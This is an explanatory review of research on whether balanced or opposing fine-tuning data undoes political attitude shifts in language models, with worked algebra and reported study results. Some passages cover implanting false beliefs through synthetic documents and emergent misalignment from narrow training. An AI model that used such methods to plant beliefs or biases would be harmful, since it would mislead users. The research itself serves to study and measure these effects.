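# Does balanced training data cancel the attitude shifts caused by one-sided data?

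## What is being asked and how an attitude shift is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. They or a customer often then train it further on a much smaller set of text chosen for some purpose, such as answering questions in a company's house style. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before fine-tuning is called the starting model. For each example in the set, the training software compares the model's predictions with the words that follow, then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make those words slightly more probable. The model uses the same parameters for every subject, so training on a text about taxes can also change what it writes about policing.

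This does happen. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and the model's answers moved right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. The sets can be small: about 100 one-sided examples were enough to shift a model in the experiments of Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*

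The obvious remedy for one-sided training data is to add text for the other side. The amount of the attitude shift this removes should be measurable, but the result depends on how one defines attitude, balance and removal.

### In what sense a model has an attitude

In social psychology, an attitude is a summary evaluation of an object, person or issue, a predisposition to respond to it favourably or unfavourably. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) applies this definition to language models. Psychologists also include emotion, but work on models can leave that out and keep the predisposition. A model then has an attitude towards a policy if its answers favour or oppose the policy with some regularity across rewordings and repeated runs. This leaves open whether the model experiences anything. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024)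 wrote of opinions "manifested in" models to avoid suggesting that models hold them as people do.

In simple decisions, models choose regularly enough for their leanings to be measured. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options with graded attributes, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy and safety. A simple statistical model of those choices predicted 80% of new ones. The attribute that a model named as decisive matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time, which is a reason to measure a model's leanings rather than ask it to describe them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports similar regularity in the most capable models. One inferred internal state was enough to reconstruct behaviour across 16 different prompts, with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.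 Answers on contested politics are less regular, as the questionnaires below show.

An attitude shift is then the change in this pattern between the starting model and the model after training.

### Four remedies that people call balance

Suppose a city is debating a charge for driving into its centre, and a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 essays in favour. Four different changes to the set might all be called balancing it.

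- Balance within documents: every text presents both sides. "The charge would clear the air on the ring road, but night-shift nurses with no bus home would pay it too."
- Balance across documents: 500 essays argue for the charge, and 500 others read like this one: "Scrap the charge. It taxes people for living where the rent is low."
- Neutral filler: the added text takes no side on the question. "Cover the dough and leave it somewhere warm for an hour."
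- A correction attached to a claim: the essay stays and a notice follows it. "The essay above states that the charge halved traffic. This is false; traffic fell by 6%."

The essays against the charge are counter-content, text that supports the opposite position. The bread recipe is neutral filler, which contains no argument and can only dilute the one-sided text. The correction concerns a fact, and a reader could accept it and still support the charge. We have no reason to expect these to work equally well, so a result for one should not count as a result for another. Graham and colleagues tested two kinds of balancing data in the same study. Their "balanced" set contains a balanced answer to each economics question, which is balance within documents. Their separate one-to-one mix adds generic assistant data, which is neutral filler.

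### Two meanings of "neutralise"

Suppose the starting model favours the charge in 70% of its answers, and in 50% after training on a balanced set. Did balancing the data cancel its effect on the model's attitude?

After balanced training, the model is neutral in the sense that it is midway between the two sides, which may be what someone building an even-handed adviser wants. But the balanced set shifted the model's attitudes by 20 points, so the model is not neutral in the sense of having kept its original opinions. Someone who fine-tunes a model on economics and doesn't want to change its politics wants this second kind of neutrality.

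The two meanings coincide only when the starting model has no lean, and starting models usually have one. Chen and colleagues found that all four unmodified models they examined leaned left on gender and race. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) places most of eight more recent models on the libertarian left. Graham and colleagues report that even the models they trained on balanced answers ended to the right of the starting model. Those models did not return to the start, but if the starting model leaned left, they could have moved towards the middle.

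The middle is also hard to locate. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judge models score sample answers on a scale where positive means left. A clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5, so an answer written to be balanced would score as mildly left-wing. It is easier to check whether a model has returned to its starting point, because subtracting one score from another on the same scale cancels any error in where zero is set.

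### The share removed

Call the shift that remains after adding counter-content or filler the residual shift. Then:

share removed = 1 − (residual shift ÷ shift from one-sided data alone)

If one-sided essays move a model by 20 points, and the same essays plus counter-content move it by 10, the share removed is 50%. The calculation has to include the sign of each shift. For example, if essays in favour move the model from 70% to 90%, and adding counter-content brings it down to 50%, the original shift is +20 and the residual shift is −20. The share removed is then 200%, which means the counter-content overshot. Without the signs, the share removed would be 0%, as if the counter-content had no effect.

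Although the share is a percentage without units, shares from several studies can't simply be averaged, because the share depends on the scale used to measure the shift. For example, a model might favour the charge in 50% of answers at the start, 98% after one-sided training and 90% after the remedy. In percentage points, the remedy removed 8 of 48 points, or 17% of the shift. In log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a favourable answer divided by the chance of an unfavourable one, a natural scale for probabilities), it removed 44% for the same answers. The results differ because, near 100%, a large change in the model's underlying tendency changes the percentage only slightly.

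Real instruments can differ in both their units and the relative size of the shifts they measure. On free text scored by a judge model, Graham and colleagues measured average shifts of −0.19 for right-leaning training and +0.17 for left-leaning training. On OpinionsQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions, the partisan score moved by about −0.04 and +0.02, respectively. The two shifts were therefore nearly equal in size on free text, but the right shift was about twice the left on OpinionsQA. With a left shift of only 0.02, a measurement error of 0.01 in the residual would also change the share removed by 50 percentage points. Shares are comparable if and only if the instrument, the questions and the starting model are the same.

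### The instruments

Forced-choice questionnaires are the most common way to measure attitude shifts. The Political Compass Test consists of 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option, and yields an economic and a social score between −10 and +10. The case for such tests is mostly practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the fixed format loses much of what a model might write, but its design involves millions of responses, and generating a long answer for each would cost too much.

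When Röttger and colleagues removed the instruction to pick an option, several of their ten models gave no valid answers. They also compared forced choices with free-text opinions in two of the models. On about a third of the propositions, the model mostly agreed when choosing an option but mostly disagreed when writing. Small changes in wording also mattered. Asking how Mistral 7B "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0.

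Those models date from early 2024, but newer work also finds faults in the questionnaire. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the test's hidden scoring rule by submitting random answer sheets. Only 18 propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one. Moving from one extreme option to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per item and the social score by 0.47, so a few changed answers on economics can look like a large shift in attitude. A model that always picks the first option on the list scores +4.36 on the social axis, well into authoritarian territory, regardless of the propositions' content. Averaging over reversed option orders removes this artefact, but it also places content-blind answering at the centre. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, chose "strongly" options for nearly four-fifths of the items, in directions no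 better than chance, and scored as a centrist. Training that merely scrambles a model's answers would therefore be mistaken for successful balancing.

Scoring free-text answers comes closer to how people use models. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label each answer left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), averaged the labels, and subtracted the starting model's average, which gives a shift between −2 and +2. The main weakness of this method is that a judge model's own leanings cannot be separated from its labels, as *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the averaged scores of three judge models correlated with human ratings at 0.626 across 100 answers, taken from the condition where the judges agreed least. That correlation is high enough to trust the general direction of the scores, but not the score of any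 single answer. A judge may also react to partisan phrasing rather than to the position. Chen and colleagues raised this concern about their own results, and the shifts reappeared with both the Political Compass Test and a different judge.

Evasion is also a problem, because an answer that commits to nothing looks balanced. The judge prompt in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) therefore includes a separate helpfulness score, so that evasive answers do not get full marks. *Poli-Bias* (2026) takes decent precautions by using a judge from a different developer than any of the tested models, a second judge to rescore everything, and a comparison with human annotators.

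Researchers can measure attitudes without a judge by reading off the probability the model assigns to each answer option instead of letting it pick one. *Political Plasticity* (2026) uses the average probability of "Yes" and repeats the test with inverted questions to detect whether a model tends to agree regardless of the question. This method can detect a drop from 95% to 60% in the probability of the same option, which a questionnaire that records only the chosen option would miss. But these probabilities are measured just before the model answers, and Debevc and colleagues found that letting a model write out its view first systematically changes the score.

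Internal probes measure the activity of a model's artificial neurons rather than its answers. Researchers record this activity while the model processes text, and train a small classifier to recognise some property in it, such as a political slant. A probe can detect a change that no question has yet revealed, but it can also detect information that the model never uses when it answers. A probe reading alone is therefore evidence that the model contains the information, but not that it holds an attitude.

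### What moves a compass score

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tried to separate the factors that influence a model's score on the test. They fine-tuned four small open models separately on each of eight datasets. Four of the datasets had political content, such as news articles and political question-and-answer sessions, and four did not, such as film reviews and mathematics problems. They then gave the test to the 32 fine-tuned models and the four original models, using ten prompt wordings and several generation settings, and collected 2,693 completed tests. To find which factors affected the score, they used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them.

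Generation settings, such as the amount of randomness in word choice, mostly had little effect. Prompt wording had a clear effect in all four models, and so did fine-tuning, except on Falcon's economic score. In Gemma and Mistral, the size of the shift from fine-tuning also depended on the wording of the prompt. A before-and-after comparison with one prompt can therefore overstate or understate the shift, and nobody could tell which from that comparison alone.

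By the study's own count, neutral datasets shifted scores significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political datasets did so in 24 of 32. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the content of the data makes no difference. That seems too strong, because these counts don't measure the size or direction of the shifts, and the detailed results show differences in both. News articles moved Gemma's social score by 2.0 points, while film reviews moved it 0.35 points the other way. Mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for political questions and answers. The study does establish that almost any fine-tuning can move a compass score, so a shift after political training is not by itself evidence that the political content caused it.

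### The controls a convincing study needs

The first requirement is to use one-sided sets in both directions, with the same questions and the same style. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the fine-tuned models expressed political opinions unlike those of the starting model, but with no clear partisan direction. The paper acknowledges that the models may just have learned to voice opinions at all, or become less coherent. Opposite sets help to separate such general drift from the effect of content. In the economics experiment, the judge-scored shifts were −0.19 and +0.17. Their average is −0.01, so there was almost no common drift, and half the distance between them, 0.18, is the part that depends on which side the text supported.

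A study also needs a balanced set and a neutral set of the same size, and it should state whether the balance is within documents or across them. The neutral set is needed because replacing 500 of the 1,000 essays for the city's charge with 500 against it both adds opposing arguments and halves the amount of text in favour. Only a third model, trained on 500 essays in favour and 500 recipes, can separate these two effects. If the recipes reduce the shift as much as the opposing essays do, the opposing arguments had no effect beyond replacing text in favour.

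Two training runs on identical data can produce models that answer differently if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples. Kamal and colleagues trained with three seeds on one dataset, but they compared the quality of the resulting summaries, not the compass scores. Their thousands of completed tests give precise scores for 36 particular models but don't show how much those scores would change if the models were retrained on the same data. A residual shift of three points is hard to interpret until someone repeats the training and finds that the scores differ between runs by much less than three points.

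## What theory and small controlled corpora predict for contradictory text

Simple algebra predicts how large a shift should remain after training on a balanced set, and where that prediction could fail. The algebra is only an illustration because it simplifies each essay to a single choice between two sides, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Researchers have also trained models on deliberately contradictory text, mostly about sums and invented people rather than opinions, and the results test some of these predictions.

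### Frequency matching

Take again the debate over the city's driving charge. Let p be the probability that a model argues for the charge when the subject comes up, and let q be the fraction of training essays that do. Training reduces the loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each training text. Averaged over the set, the loss is:

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

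The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. So if nothing else distinguishes the essays, the best-fitting model argues each side as often as it appears in them, which is called frequency matching. With 500 essays on each side, the loss is 0.780 for a model that favours the charge 70% of the time and 0.693 for one that favours it 50% of the time, so training moves the model towards 50%.

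A model at 50% would write a committed essay for the charge half the time and a committed essay against it the other half, because the set contains only committed essays. If a judge scores these +1 and −1, the average is zero. A moderate model, which always weighed cleaner air against the night-shift nurse's fare, would also average zero, but a reader could tell the two models apart from a single answer each. A study of balance across documents should therefore report the spread of the scores as well as their average. Balance within documents ought to produce the moderate model, since every training text is already two-sided.

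A questionnaire that records only the model's most likely answer can also exaggerate a tiny residual shift. If the model's probability of favouring the charge changes from 0.52 to 0.48, the recorded rate changes from 100% to 0%.

### The less expected side pulls harder

A training step acts on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than on p itself. Differentiating the loss for one essay shows that an essay for the charge raises the log-odds by 1 − p and an essay against it lowers them by p, each multiplied by a small step size. At p = 0.7, the changes are +0.3 and −0.7 times the step size, so one essay from each side lowers the log-odds by 0.4 times the step size.

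| Model's starting probability of favouring the charge | Pull of an essay for | Pull of an essay against | Net pull of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The model already gave the essay in favour a high probability, so training on it changes the model little. The average pull per essay is q − p, which is zero only when the share of essays in favour (q) equals the model's probability of producing one (p). Keeping this model at 70% would require a set with 70% of essays in favour, or about 429 essays against the charge for every 1,000 in favour. The pull of a 50/50 set towards the middle may partly explain why Graham and colleagues' balanced models moved right, if they began on the left.

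The share removed then depends heavily on the starting point, even when the data and the final models are identical. Suppose one-sided essays bring any model to 95% and balanced essays bring any model to 50%. For a model that began at 70%, the original shift is +25 points and the residual is −20, so the share removed is 180%. For a model that began at 30%, the original shift is +65 points and the residual is +20, so the share removed is 69%.

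The length of training also matters, because each pair of essays shifts the model less as it nears 50%. With a step size of 0.1, the model needs about 15 pairs to go from 70% to 60%, and another 14 to reach 55%. A short run on balanced data will leave some of the starting lean in place, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the training preserved the model's views.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a much more general version of this result. They track the fraction of a model's answers that fall in a chosen class, such as safe answers or positive film reviews. They split the change in this fraction during fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current state. In the simplest case of their formula, with a balanced set and equally varied text on both sides, the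 driving force is zero and the rebound force is proportional to 0.3 − 0.7, the same −0.4 as above. The formula also predicts a stronger rebound when the model's text on its favoured side is repetitive.

Their experiments fine-tuned small open models one way, for instance towards safe answers, and then the other way, instead of mixing the two kinds of text. The models quickly returned to their baseline, however long the first stage had lasted. A few steps of training on benign answers also removed most emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

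Huang and colleagues repeated the first training on models whose scores had returned to about the baseline. The longer the original first stage had been, the faster the models shifted again. This held for safety, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. So opposing text can remove 100% of the measured shift and still leave a model that is easier to push the same way again. Huang and colleagues describe their experiments only as consistent with the theory, because nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large model.

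### What the two sides have in common

Real essays for and against a charge have much in common, unlike the exact opposites considered so far. Suppose an essay in favour changes the model's parameters by c + d and an essay against changes them by c − d. The d part depends on the side taken, and c is everything else, such as a combative tone, the persona of a newspaper columnist, or the habit of bringing up traffic. After training on one essay of each kind, the d terms cancel and the parameters have changed by 2c.

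The consequences are clearer for a whole set, if we pretend that every step has the same size:

- 1,000 essays in favour change the model by 1,000c + 1,000d.
- 500 essays on each side change it by 1,000c.
- 500 essays in favour and 500 bread recipes change it by 500c + 500d, plus whatever the recipes teach.

Opposing essays remove all of the attitude shift that comes from the side taken, but none of the shift that comes from tone or persona. Neutral text, such as recipes, removes half of each. Opposing essays should therefore work better than recipes if the shift comes mainly from the side taken, and worse if it comes mainly from tone or persona.

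Whether c counts as an attitude shift depends on what it does to the answers. It could make the model more willing to take sides, which would not show up in an average on a left–right scale. It could also move the answers in one political direction. If a certain kind of indignant prose in the training data came mostly from one party, two essays in that style with opposite conclusions may both move the model towards that party.

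Work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internals, relies on the same decomposition. *Steering by Influence* (2026), for example, notes that the training signal from a single example carries its wording and subject as well as the concept of interest. The method therefore contrasts completions that contain the concept with completions that lack it, and averages over many such contrasts. Subtracting c − d from c + d leaves 2d. Training on both texts adds them instead, which leaves 2c, the part that the steering method tries to remove.

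*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence of a shared part. The researchers taught false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by synthetic document fine-tuning, or training on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the plainest version of the method, the models brought up the claim in answers to distantly related questions. They also sometimes named it when asked which false claim they had recently learned in training, and did so at a similar rate when asked which true claim they had recently learned.

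The subject had become more salient regardless of whether the question presented the claim as true or false. Documents giving the temperature as 350°F would probably have made oven temperatures even more salient, though the study did not test this. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced the effect, as the algebra predicts for neutral filler.

### Cues that keep the two sides apart

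Cancellation can also fail because the model can learn different probabilities for different contexts. Suppose every essay for the charge begins with the name of one newspaper and every essay against it begins with the name of another. A model that ignores the names can do no better than p = 0.5, a loss of 0.693 per essay, while a model that uses them can predict the side every time and reduce that loss to zero. Training therefore rewards the model for learning both stances and tying each to its newspaper.

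A model can lower its loss by learning even an imperfect cue. If the newspaper's name correctly indicates the side 90% of the time, the best achievable loss is 0.325, less than half the loss without it. Political writing is full of such cues, because people who disagree about a tax often have different names for it. After training on a balanced set, a model could average 50% support for each side over all prompts and still support whichever side uses vocabulary like the user's. This conditional shift appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the one-sided data, so a handful of neutrally worded questions would miss it.

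Slocum and colleagues used this mechanism deliberately by putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluding the tag from the training loss. The models still learned the false claim, but they brought it up less often where it was irrelevant, because the tag was absent there. The tag had little effect on how deeply the models believed the claim.

An effect of this kind doesn't require an explicit tag. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents Ren and Sutherland's formula for how training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another. The change depends on how wrong the model was on the training text and on how similarly the two prompts depend on the model's parameters. Two opposing essays can cancel on a question only if they are equally similar to it in this sense. "Is it fair to charge night-shift nurses for driving to work?" is probably closer to the essays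 against the charge, so those essays should influence the answer more.

### Where real fine-tuning departs from the algebra

The theory's most obvious simplification is to treat an essay as a single choice. An essay contains several hundred tokens (words or word fragments), and the model predicts each one separately. After "Scrap the charge", the side is hardly in doubt, so the later words do little more to train the choice of side. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* handles this by applying the formula to the first token alone. Essays that declare their side in the opening words train that choice differently from essays that reach it on the second page, and longer essays contribute more tokens, so 500 essays on each side need not have equal influence.

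Developers also usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes through the data, before the loss is as low as possible. This leaves the model somewhere between its starting lean and the lean of the data. With more passes, the model can memorise individual essays. It can then use an essay's opening words to predict the rest of that essay, so the loss can fall without the model learning any general lean.

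The steps are not constant either. Common optimisers, the procedures that turn the training signal into parameter changes, rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its signal, so pulls of 0.3 and 0.7 need not produce changes in that ratio. An essay's effect also changes as the model changes, so the simple sums of c and d no longer hold. Huang and colleagues assume that the pattern of influence between texts stays roughly stable. They defend this assumption for fine-tuning on limited data and leave open whether it holds at industrial scale.

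The largest gap concerns subjects the essays never mention. Frequency matching predicts that a model trained on balanced essays about the charge will be balanced on the charge, but it makes no prediction about policing or immigration. Shifts on those subjects depend on which parameters the essays happened to change, and the two sides can make opposite claims about traffic without changing those parameters in opposite ways.

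### What models learn from contradictory sums

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested frequency matching under unusually controlled conditions by training small models from scratch on a corpus of 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so the corpus was balanced across documents. Some wrong solutions contained a random error, while others followed one false rule throughout, such as multiplying out a(b + c) as ab + c.

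Krestnikov shows that comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong answer is biased toward the correct one. If half the answers in the training data are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, a model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison. He therefore added up the probabilities of the correct answer and every wrong answer the error generator could produce, and computed the correct answer's share of that total. On this measure, a model that matches the frequencies scores exactly 0.500, however many wrong answers are possible.

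The table gives the correct answer's share in per cent, by the number of parameters in the model, averaged over four training runs.

| Wrong solutions in the training data | 3.5 million | 12 million | 26 million | 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| One consistent false rule | 43.5 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| One consistent false rule, answers of equal length only | 46.7 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

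Only the largest of these models favoured the correct answer over random errors, by nine points. The biased test would have given the same models a win rate of 87.4%. The smaller models' very low shares are partly an artefact, because small models assign probability to strings that never occurred in training. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, the preference emerged at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

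There was no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule at any size. The small shortfall below 50% arose mostly because the wrong answers were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, which shows how little it takes to unbalance a balanced set. The result also held for real prose. Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the original paragraphs won between 45.9% and 48.7% of comparisons.

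When the proportions were unequal, the models favored the rule that most of the texts supported. With 60% of the texts supporting the false rule, the smallest model assigned the false answer a higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and with 80% it did so in 90%. These figures count how often the false answer was more probable, not by how much, so they exaggerate a small preference, as a questionnaire does when it records only the most likely answer.

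Political positions resemble the consistent rule more than the random slips. Someone who knows that a columnist opposes the charge can predict most of what the columnist will write about it. For opinions, these results therefore suggest that a model matches how often each view appears, with no built-in advantage for the better-supported side. They also suggest that counter-content could underperform if it is inconsistent. If the essays against the charge contradict one another, with one calling for abolition, another for doubling it and a third for exempting vans, the opposition might get less than half of the probability despite having half of the texts. That extrapolates a long way from results on arithmetic, and no one has tested it on attitudes.

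Krestnikov next varied how predictable the errors were. He used larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and a fixed family of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem. When the wrong answer in the training text was chosen at random from this family, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8%. When the error depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, through a ten-entry table that a model can learn, the share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%. Rules that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn and gave shares just below 50%.

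The data don't establish that the models came to favour the learnable falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% against the wrong answer that the rule selected. Its overall share was low because the models also put probability on other wrong answers, which may only mean that they were less sure of the arithmetic. The two training sets also contained different problems. The safer conclusion is that a false side loses its disadvantage once its text becomes predictable.

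Consistency alone evidently doesn't decide the outcome, because models of every size favored the truth over one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. The correct share was 55.6% in the largest model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

In the first version of this paper, Krestnikov claimed that models favor whichever system of answers has the shorter description. The main evidence was that the correct answer's win rate rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. The corrected figures were 47.9% and 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. An attitude study could make the same mistake by comparing one standard phrase of support with one of many possible phrases of opposition.

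These experiments test where models end up after training, and frequency matching predicts this well. They don't test the unequal pull, because models trained from scratch have no initial lean.

### Whether the source of a text matters

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models of the time did not weight every text equally, contrary to what frequency matching assumes. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of biographical details, such as different birth dates and employers. Five texts in one style supported one set, and five in another style supported the other. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, on all the texts, then checked which version of each detail it gave more probability in short, plain test sentences.

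With equal numbers of texts, 50% would mean that style had no effect. The models preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons and to the social media version in 60.7%. They preferred correctly spelled texts to misspelled ones in 59.5%, and favored newspapers and scientific reports equally. The preference varied by type of fact. The models chose the newspaper's version over the novel's for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. Writing the test sentences in the style of a novel did not make the models more likely to choose the novel's version, so they were not just matching the style of the test sentences.

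Li and colleagues then asked where such preferences come from. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and added further texts, in a neutral style, that agreed with one group or the other. When the two groups had equal support, the preference stayed near 50%. When one group had more support, the model also gave more probability to that group's claims about other people, for whom there was no supporting text. This happened even when the only difference between the groups was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. Balanced support also erased the existing preference for newspapers over novels, and 9-to-1 support for the novels reversed it.

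Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already proposed that models might learn in this way which documents to rely on. If so, adding an equal number of opposing documents may not be enough to balance the data. A thousand polished newspaper columns for the charge may well have more effect than a thousand misspelled forum posts against it.

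Slocum and colleagues looked for this effect in synthetic document fine-tuning and mostly didn't find it. Their standard set was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, all supporting one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none made no difference to how far the models adopted the claim. Making the documents look more realistic also had little effect. The models adopted the claim more when the documents agreed with one detailed account of it and stated it directly. Varying the documents also helped, but only on questions about the claim's indirect consequences.

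The two studies have different results on whether a text that looks reliable has more influence. Much of the difference probably comes from their designs. Li and colleagues set two versions of a fact against each other with five texts each, so a slight advantage for one style could decide the comparison. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents, and nothing in the fine-tuning set contradicted them, so a more respectable source could add little.

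They also varied different things. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in a document but mostly kept its style. When they replaced technical language with lay language, belief in the claim fell somewhat on some of their tests. This is consistent with the preference for formal text, although the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

The designs do not explain everything, because if models learn which sources tend to agree with the rest of their training data, they should already treat a famous institution as reliable after the original training, and citing it should have helped at least a little. A direct test would cite famous institutions on one side of a contradictory set and invented ones on the other, with the same style and number of documents on each side. Until someone runs that test, experiments on balanced data should match the two sides for style and spelling as well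 as number, because a difference in style or spelling could produce a residual shift unrelated to the arguments.

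## Fine-tuning experiments that include a balanced or opposing set

For their economics experiment, Graham and colleagues used a language model to write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of the 200 questions, all in the same dry academic prose. The experiment gives the most direct evidence on how balanced fine-tuning data affects a model's attitudes, but the balance is entirely within documents. No training set combined right-leaning and left-leaning answers, so the experiment doesn't test balance across documents or the addition of opposing content to one-sided data.

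The three answers on the best tax base show what the labels mean. The right-leaning answer argues that taxes on capital and profits do great economic damage, and that taxing consumption avoids taxing savings twice. The left-leaning answer argues that a progressive system must tax capital income and wealth, and cites recent reforms as evidence that governments can do so without massive avoidance. The balanced answer first says that it is efficient to tax goods people buy at almost any price, then objects that these goods are often necessities.

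### What the three sets did to GPT-4.1

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. They trained each copy on its 200 answers four times and updated it after every answer, for 800 updates in total. The fine-tuned models and the starting model then answered questions on ten subjects outside economics, five times each. GPT-4.1 also scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift is the fine-tuned model's mean score minus the starting model's, so a negative shift is a move to the right. The table below uses averages from the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly from the headline averages of −0.19 and +0.17.

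The shifts from one-sided training spread surprisingly far, to answers about holidays, food and even physical directions, though answers to 46 control questions on subjects such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. On 160 questions such as which way to turn at a fork, the starting model picked the option associated with "right" 46.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% after right-leaning training and 42.3% after left-leaning training.

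Training text that isn't about economics can also shift attitudes. Training on 100 short answers about music, in which one persona prefers country and the other hip-hop, produced average shifts of −0.22 and +0.15 on the same ten subjects. Fifty answers written in the style of a progressive human-resources consultant produced a shift of +0.15. Graham and colleagues wrote no balanced version of these two sets, but they wrote two additional balanced versions of the economics material. One rephrases the same answers in the friendly tone of a chat assistant, and the other consists of answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance.

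| Subject | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Balanced, academic | Balanced, assistant tone | Balanced, practical finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Moral reasoning | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
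| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Health | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | −0.203 | +0.194 | −0.053 | −0.015 | −0.006 |

The model trained on balanced academic answers ended to the right of the starting model on all ten subjects, and every 95% confidence interval for the shift excludes zero. Those intervals cover only variation between questions. Graham and colleagues trained one model per set, so nobody knows how much the average shift of −0.053 would change if they repeated the training.

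The balanced answers replaced the one-sided ones rather than being added to them, so the share of the shift removed shows what a customer would gain by rewriting a slanted training set. Rewriting the right-leaning answers removes 74% of the shift. Rewriting the left-leaning answers removes 127%, which leaves the model to the right of where it started. Compared with one-sided sets in the matching style, balanced answers in the assistant tone remove 88% of the right-leaning shift and 109% of the left-leaning shift, and the practical finance answers remove 95% and 104%. These last two sets do well at returning the model to its original opinions, but practical finance also had less than a third as many examples.

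### A second model and other instruments

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. They used the same training files but trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money. The one-sided shifts were smaller than before, at −0.039 for the right-leaning set and +0.087 for the left-leaning set. The balanced set moved Gemma by −0.060, further right than the right-leaning set did. The confidence intervals of the two rightward shifts just overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, replacing the right-leaning answers with balanced ones would have increased the rightward shift.

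They also tested Gemma without a judge, on 159 questions that force a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. For GPT-4.1, they used the 1,506 OpinionsQA questions, which come from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer options with the answers Americans gave. The partisan score is the model's closeness to Democrats minus its closeness to Republicans.

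The table gives the share removed for all four tests. The first share compares the balanced set with the right-leaning set, and the second compares the balanced set with the left-leaning set.

| Test | Right-leaning shift | Left-leaning shift | Balanced shift | Share of right shift removed | Share of left shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, judged free text | −0.203 | +0.194 | −0.053 | 74% | 127% |
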